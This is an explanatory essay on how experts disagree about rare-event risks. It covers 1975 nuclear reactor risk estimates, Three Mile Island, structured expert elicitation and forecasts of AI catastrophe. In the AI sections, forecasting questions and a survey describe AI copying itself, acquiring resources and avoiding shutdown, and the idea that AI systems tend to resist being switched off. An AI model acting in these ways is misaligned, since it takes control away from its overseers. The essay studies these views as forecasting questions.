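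A map in any field that presents two conclusions as rivals should let readers find out whether the two camps would still disagree if they used the same data to answer the same question. Stirling and Mayer's oilseed rape interviews meet this standard more easily than the chart of energy studies, because all the participants scored the same six options at the same time and explained their scores.

Sorting the differences requires judgement, because a careless analyst could dismiss a real dispute as a mistake. In Hohmeyer's 1988 study, charges for using up natural resources and for public spending on research together made up over 80 per cent of his lower estimate for nuclear power. Sundqvist and Soderholm consider the resource charge questionable, because the prices of most such resources have fallen over time, which suggests that the resources are not becoming scarcer. That is a good economic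 argument, but someone who believes that future generations are entitled to a share of the world's uranium might not accept a falling price as an answer.

The same goes for using control costs. This method produced bad figures for sulphur dioxide, but Sundqvist and Soderholm suggest it may also have a different ethical basis from the standard method. Pollution limits come from a political process in which people can argue as citizens about what is right, whereas the standard method adds up what individuals would pay for their own benefit. An analyst who discards all such studies as errors should therefore say so and explain why, as CoRWM did for the options it dropped, so that readers can object.

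Without the two disputed charges, Hohmeyer's lower estimate for nuclear power falls from 7.17 cents to less than 1.5. Burtraw and colleagues also find that nuclear power generally has low external costs, apart from the remote chance of a very serious accident. Sundqvist and Soderholm doubt that it is very useful to put money values on such accidents or on radioactive waste, because people have little experience of either and may have no settled preferences for economists to measure.

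## The 1975 estimate of nuclear reactor accident risk

Estimating the risk of a reactor accident requires a probability, but in the early 1970s there was almost no operating record from which to derive one. Even by 1975, American power reactors of the main types had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), without a meltdown. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability instead. About 60 people worked on the project for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, and it published their report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which specialists usually call WASH-1400.

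*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two unsuccessful attempts to estimate the risk in the 1960s. One contractor concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, part judgement and part calculation, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish them. When Rasmussen proposed a new method, Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, wondered whether they dared try it "till we really know how".

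The AEC also wanted the new estimate to refute a study it had commissioned in 1957. This had become a priority because opponents of nuclear power liked to quote the study, which found that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people but could not calculate how likely such an accident was.

### Fault trees and event trees

Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of a meltdown by combining the probabilities of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes, because they had data on these but could not count meltdowns themselves. They used diagrams called fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible consequences.

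Suppose, as an invented example, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then has to work. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both pumps need. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 10,000. The fault tree for emergency cooling gives:

both pumps fail = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

cooling fails = 1/10,000 (pumps) + 1/10,000 (valve) = 1/5,000

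Engineers multiply the probabilities of failure where several parts must all fail, and add them where any one failure is enough. Adding overstates the total, but only slightly when the probabilities are small. The event tree then starts from the broken pipe. In this tree, the building around the reactor holds in nine out of ten meltdowns.

| Emergency cooling | Building | Result | Chance per year |
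|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No melt | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Melt, little radioactivity escapes | About 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fails | Fails | Melt, large release | 1 in 50 million |

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that when one pump fails, the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too, because a flood has filled the pump room or a mechanic has made the same mistake on both. Both pumps then fail 1 time in 1,000, and the chance of a melt rises from 1 in 5 million a year to about 1 in 900,000. A third pump would reduce the chance of losing all the pumps to 1 in a million if failures were independent, but it would hardly help here because the flood would stop all three.

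Engineers were already arguing about failures with shared causes before the study began. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Even the lowest of these estimates was 40 billion times General Electric's figure. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

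### As unlikely as a meteorite

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. They expected most melts to kill nobody. To estimate the worse cases, they used a computer to model 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They put the probability of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, or 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors. In the executive summary, they wrote that a meteorite was just as likely to hit an American population centre and kill 1,000 people. They gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

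The meteorite comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident, so its readers would not learn about later cancers. The team said in a footnote that they had no comparable figures for long-term illness after other kinds of disaster. But their table of delayed effects showed that an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 cancers a year, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted for 30 years. For 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, 100 times the chance of the meteorite strike. The cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that the same population would get every year anyway.

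The team conceded that they could not prove they had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. In Stirling's terms, they treated the problem as one of risk or uncertainty and assumed that little ignorance remained. They were more careful about values, and left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC was less careful, and announced in its press release that the risk from nuclear plants was "very low" compared with other natural and man-made risks.

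### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, especially its summary, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the combination of fault trees and event trees the best available tool, provided that the data were adequate. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis said on the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

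Their most damaging example concerned shared causes. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred stops all three, it is 1 in a million. The team had no good reason to choose a figure between these limits, so they multiplied the two and took the square root:

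√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion

An ordinary average would have been just as easy to justify:

½ × (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million

The second answer is 500 times the first, although both rest on the same evidence. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". When data were this poor, they preferred to give upper and lower bounds instead of a single number, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. The independent figure of 1 in a trillion was too low to be a sensible bound.

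They also objected that the team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Some of those lacked an automatic pump switch that made a core melt ten times less likely in one kind of accident. They were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team believed. The team had also made errors that overstated the risk. It had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and one arbitrary adjustment had raised the estimate.

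Understating the uncertainty can also change a decision, because it lowers the mean. The team reported medians and assumed a log-normal distribution, which is skewed so that its mean is higher than its median. Suppose the figure of 1 in 20,000 is a median, and the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of five of it. The mean is then about 1 in 12,000. If the factor is 25 instead, the mean is about 1 in 3,000. An expected-value calculation uses the mean, so the wider range makes the reactor look about four times as dangerous, even with the same median.

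The nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, disputed part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that Rasmussen's figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's colleagues, disagreed in the other direction. In a footnote to the review's summary, he doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could establish. The review therefore delivered a verdict but also published a dissent.

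### From the NRC's retreat to Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, its chairman told Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It also stopped regarding the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs where they had enough data. Anyone who asked the NRC for the study would also get the Lewis review and the NRC's statement.

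Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. They also thought the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the water running.

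Rasmussen's team had anticipated much of this. They had found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences, and that operators' mistakes contributed substantially to the risk. But regulators had continued to concentrate on large leaks. The President's Commission said that on the study's figures "such an accident should have been expected" in the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run. The headline figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gave only a 2 per cent chance of a core melt over that period, so the detailed findings on small leaks were more useful than the total.

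But the two reactors the team had analysed, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, were not made by Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied Three Mile Island. The best warning came from an incident at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, in September 1977. A valve stuck open there too, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. A company engineer wrote in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but nobody passed instructions on to other plants.

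The study also gave a poor idea of what the accident would cost. The executive summary put the most likely property damage from a core melt at less than $1 million, but in a note the team excluded damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity. The President's Commission estimated the cost of Three Mile Island at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor. Nearly 90 per cent of that was for the two items the team had left out. The $1 million figure covered only the neighbours' losses, while an electricity company deciding whether to build a reactor needed an estimate of its own losses.

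### Publishing the uncertainty

The Three Mile Island accident did more to promote risk assessment than any defence by the method's supporters. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian, Wellock, writes that inquiries after the accident called for greater use of the method. By 1982 the NRC was using it in licensing reviews and to set priorities for research and inspections. Wellock thinks it helped that analysts could concentrate on making reactors safer and no longer had to prove them the safest of all technologies.

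The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and came out in final form in 1990. Its analysts used expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts, for the questions that mattered most to the result. They chose specialists with differing opinions, trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities, and recorded their reasoning. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the procedure as a response to criticism from Lewis and from a later committee that reviewed the first draft. Outside reviewers also examined the second draft, as Taylor (1990) reported to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

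For the Surry plant, the NRC then drew 200 sets of values for the uncertain inputs and calculated the accident risk for each set, which produced a distribution instead of one number. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, a part of the study, shows each plant's chance of core damage as a bar covering the middle 90 per cent of its distribution. The top of a bar is between 10 and 100 times the bottom. Readers can therefore compare a plant with a safety limit by checking how much of the distribution is below the limit. If the median is at the limit, there is an even chance that the plant exceeds it.

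Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI disagreed about how often strong earthquakes would occur, and the analysts published a separate result for each estimate instead of blending them. They also warned readers to be cautious about any figure below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysis might have left out some kinds of accident. Rasmussen's team had published probabilities as low as 1 in a billion.

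The new study also included a source of leaks that the old one had missed. Experience had shown that the seals on a reactor's main cooling pumps could fail, and including these failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. Surry's estimated overall chance of core damage was still lower than in 1975, partly because its owner had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other.

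Critics still thought the calculations too favourable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, complained that risk assessors assumed plants always met their safety requirements, although inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year. Assessors also assumed that plants had no design faults and that ageing did not damage them. Better elicitation cannot correct such assumptions if nobody asks the experts about them. Probabilistic risk assessment has nevertheless become standard in American regulation, where the NRC combines the resulting numbers with qualitative engineering judgement.

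### The estimate against the accident record

Half a century of reactor operation now allows a rough check of the 1975 figure. The table uses rounded totals for reactor-years and counts accidents rather than reactors, because the three meltdowns at Fukushima had the same cause.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Accidents with a major core melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to Three Mile Island (1979) | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
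| United States, to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, to Fukushima (2011) | 14,000 | 0.7 | 3 |

The American record is compatible with the estimate. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years would be about 22 per cent. The world record is harder to reconcile with the estimate, since the chance of three or more accidents would be about 3 per cent. One of the three, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a Soviet reactor design that Rasmussen's team never claimed to cover. If Chernobyl is excluded, two accidents remain, and the chance of at least two is about 16 per cent. The count leaves out smaller partial melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France.

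The worldwide rate was roughly 1 accident in 4,700 reactor-years, or 1 in 2,800 counting each melted reactor separately. These rates are four to seven times Rasmussen's figure. His estimate was still respectable for an event with no track record, especially compared with the estimates of the 1960s, but the gap supports Lewis's view that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found that the 1975 probabilities were consistent with the 1979 accident, but a single accident is a weak test.

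Nobody can check the figures for the worst accidents this way. At 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, 400 reactors would have to run for 250,000 years, on average, to produce one accident that quickly killed 1,000 people.

Fukushima shows that analysts can identify the right kind of accident and still misjudge its likelihood. NUREG-1150 found that the largest contributor to risk at Peach Bottom was a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside electricity and its emergency generators. The NRC's analysts thought a blackout there unlikely because the plant had four well-maintained diesel generators. Peach Bottom's reactors are similar to those that melted at Fukushima in March 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside supply and a tsunami about 15 metres high then flooded the generators and switchgear. As with the pumps in the invented example, the number of generators mattered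 much less than whether one event could stop them all.

### Testing the experts first

The NUREG-1150 analysts gave their experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on a test. Each expert answers questions from their own field whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5 per cent of the time and above the high figure 5 per cent of the time.

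Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore expect one true answer to fall below the range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. A second score, for information, is higher when the ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and analysts can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a minimum. In this invented example, three volcanologists took the test and then estimated the chance of an eruption.

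| Volcanologist | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 75% | 10% |
| Second | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3 | Almost 0 | 60% |
| Third | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |

The second volcanologist gave narrow ranges, but half the true answers fell outside them. The chance of an eruption would be 30 per cent with equal weights, but it is 12.5 per cent with Cooke's weights.

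Volcanologists used the method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in the mid-1990s, when the authorities had to decide whether to evacuate people. According to Resources for the Future (2010), where Cooke was a senior fellow, the volcanologists produced useful guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion. Willy Aspinall, who described the case in *Nature*, argued that people who force experts to agree confuse consensus with certainty, and that it is better to measure the uncertainty and report it to the decision-makers.

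The method works best where the test questions resemble the real one. A volcanologist who can predict next month's tremors probably knows something useful about next month's eruption. It is much less clear that someone who can predict how often pumps fail can judge the risk of a once-in-a-million-years accident, or that someone who can forecast test scores can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The analysts also choose the questions, and a different set could favour different experts. To find out whether the weights improve the forecasts, analysts have to test the weights on questions they did not use to set them.

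Weighting cannot correct for something that all the experts overlooked, such as a tsunami. It can also hide the reason for a disagreement. If the second volcanologist's 60 per cent came from a gas reading that the others had not seen, the authorities would need to know about the reading, even if that volcanologist had done badly on the test. The analysts could tell them by publishing each expert's estimate and reasons beside the weighted figure.

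## Experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real one, and no AI catastrophe has happened from which to draw them. AI researchers still often estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, which they call "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). Even experts in the same field disagree this widely. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of research.

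Experts' estimates vary partly because the questions are imprecise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no date, that "doom" can mean extinction or only a permanent loss of power, and that each estimate depends on what the expert assumes about future AI and institutions. Estimates still differ widely even when researchers give every expert the same date and definition.

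### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the aim was to compare two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future. One group was 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other was 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. Participants first forecast alone, then argued over their forecasts in teams, and could earn rewards for persuasive arguments.

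| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument did little to bring the experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer together. The experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction by nuclear war or disease than the superforecasters did, but the gap was much wider for AI.

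Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts had argued poorly. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

### What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed about

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. They asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

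The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held regular video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

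Each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have put them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent.

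The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is very hard, and that long chains of theoretical argument are a poor guide to the future. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out.

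Changing the definition of catastrophe changes the size of the gap but does not close it. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The groups came close only when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being; the concerned group gave 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent.

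Discussion did not have to end this disagreement, because the two groups clearly had different starting beliefs. One started from how slowly societies change, and the other from what happens when species compete. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs must reach the same probability once each knows the other's, but *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

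### What would change their minds

The participants looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The table gives some of the median answers. Initially, the sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the concerned group put it at 25 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
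|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to keep AI's goals in line with human ones | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
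| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

A finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, while the median concerned participant, who half expected it, would hardly react. A theoretical solution would greatly reassure the concerned group but not the sceptics, who had never put much trust in the theoretical danger. Both groups would also learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. That may be sensible, since people whose judgement you trust probably have a reason for changing their minds, but it makes agreement between the groups harder.

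AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. On these figures, that should have changed neither group's estimate by much.

Nobody could have expected a single event to settle the matter, because a forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster expects to learn. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 1 in 10 chance of later putting it at 1 per cent, because 1/10 × 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions, about copying and shutdown, would on average narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

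The study maps the disagreement well, giving the assumptions behind each position and the evidence that would change it. It should not be read as a survey of opinion, because the researchers chose people who disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. With only 11 people on each side, most of the smaller differences between questions could be due to chance.

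### Averaging the two camps

A government that wanted one number from this debate would have to combine the forecasts, and the usual ways of doing so give very different answers. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. The ordinary average is:

(0.1 + 20) ÷ 2 ≈ 10 per cent

Forecasters often prefer to average odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/999 and 1/4. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

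√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63, which is a probability of about 1.6 per cent

If the government had decided to act on any risk above 5 per cent, it would act on the ordinary average but not on the geometric mean, even though the advisers' evidence and opinions are the same in both cases.

Each rule can be justified. The ordinary average is right if the government thinks each adviser is equally likely to have the correct view of the world. The geometric mean gives a confident "almost certainly not" as much influence as a confident "almost certainly", but this can also be a weakness. If the sceptical adviser says 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the ordinary average stays at 10 per cent, but the geometric mean falls to 0.05 per cent. One of the real sceptics gave a final estimate of 0.0001 per cent, and it is hard to believe that anyone can distinguish that probability from one a thousand times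 larger.

The real forecasts have the same problem. At the end of the project, the mean for all 22 participants was about 12 per cent and the median was 2.2 per cent. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4 per cent, so the median fell between the two groups and matched nobody's forecast. The median also depended on the researchers having recruited equal numbers from each side.

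### Larger surveys

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group about why they disagreed. The 111 respondents, about 10 per cent of those who received the survey, had training or experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving probabilities.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups agreed more on what to do. Of respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a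 fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, and it made no clear difference to their views. The sceptics in the FRI study remained sceptical after weeks of reading and debate.

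A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

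On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the experts lowered both estimates to 12 per cent and gave lower estimates for every other risk too.

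These numbers look far more alarming than those from the tournament, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. The tournament's threshold, the death of 10 per cent of humanity, is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer may be more worried than their peers, and that the experts rated only risks in their own areas. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not the range of expert opinion. It would shrink with a bigger panel even if the members disagreed just as much.

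The study is more useful for separating kinds of disagreement. Experts differed over which groups and industries are exposed to each risk, which Saeri and colleagues regard as a largely empirical question that better evidence could settle. They also differed over who is responsible, for instance whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm done by the AI systems that run on it. More data would not settle this second question, because it depends on how far blame should extend along a chain of causes. Experts mostly agreed about the middle of the severity scale but split sharply over the chance of the worst outcomes.

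An official could therefore commission research on which industries are exposed and leave liability to legislators. Judgments of severity don't separate as cleanly into facts and values, because to use the scale, experts had to decide how much damage to democracy is as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by the kind of question involved, but did not test why particular experts differed. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, uses a finer division into definitions, facts, causes and morals, which would suit severity better.

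### Forecasts that depend on the pace of progress

FRI now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. It put the question twice, once for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

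| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Readers can find the figure for the pace of progress they expect, whether slow or rapid, which makes the result more useful than one blended probability. It is still incomplete, because medians don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the panel's earlier surveys, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

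The same panel's forecasts depended heavily on the size of the harm. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, so the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about this lesser kind of disaster.

Small differences in wording can also matter. In an early survey, FRI asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each outcome. But expecting a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" is not the same as giving rapid progress a 25 per cent chance. FRI corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

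### The record on AI progress

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and most underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to the test results that AI went on to achieve.

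The newer panel has probably been too cautious as well. In spring 2026 its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would be able to do software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

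This record weakens one argument for trusting the superforecasters. Some readers of the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that a complicated theory is probably wrong if it cannot persuade people who have excellent forecasting records and nothing to lose by changing their minds. But the superforecasters earned those records mainly on political questions that were open for less than a year, and on AI they have done worse than the specialists.

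Being right about AI progress would not make the concerned experts right about catastrophe. The sceptics already gave a 90 per cent chance of powerful AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their probability of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12 per cent to about 0.13 per cent.

Timing could make a bigger difference, because some sceptics relied on 2100 being too soon for AI to become dangerous. One said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. The panel's forecasts give an idea of the size of the effect. Take someone who accepts the median figures for 2100, 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid, and for simplicity ignore anything in between. If recent events raise their probability of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent, their probability of catastrophe changes as follows:

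before: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent

after: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 per cent

The risk nearly doubles, a serious change but much too small to take anyone from 0.12 to 20 per cent. The rest of the gap concerns whether powerful AI will develop harmful goals and how well people will respond, and forecasts of test scores provide almost no evidence about either. Someone who predicted every advance since 2022 could still be wrong about both. FRI leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

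Superforecasters have revised their views of AI progress faster than experts have. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The old contrast between cautious superforecasters and bold experts is therefore a poor guide to their current views on the pace of AI.

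### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past event is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use physical laws to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they regarded probabilities produced this way as feelings expressed in numbers.

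They added that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone judges very rare events well. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 per cent to every disaster on a list and another gives 0.01 per cent. If the list has 100 unrelated disasters and none happens, the first forecaster may still be right, because even at 1 per cent each there is a 37 per cent chance that none would happen. The list would need about 300 disasters for that chance to fall below 5 per cent. Forecasting tournaments do not have hundreds of comparable questions about the end of civilisation, so a person who habitually exaggerates tiny risks could still score very well.

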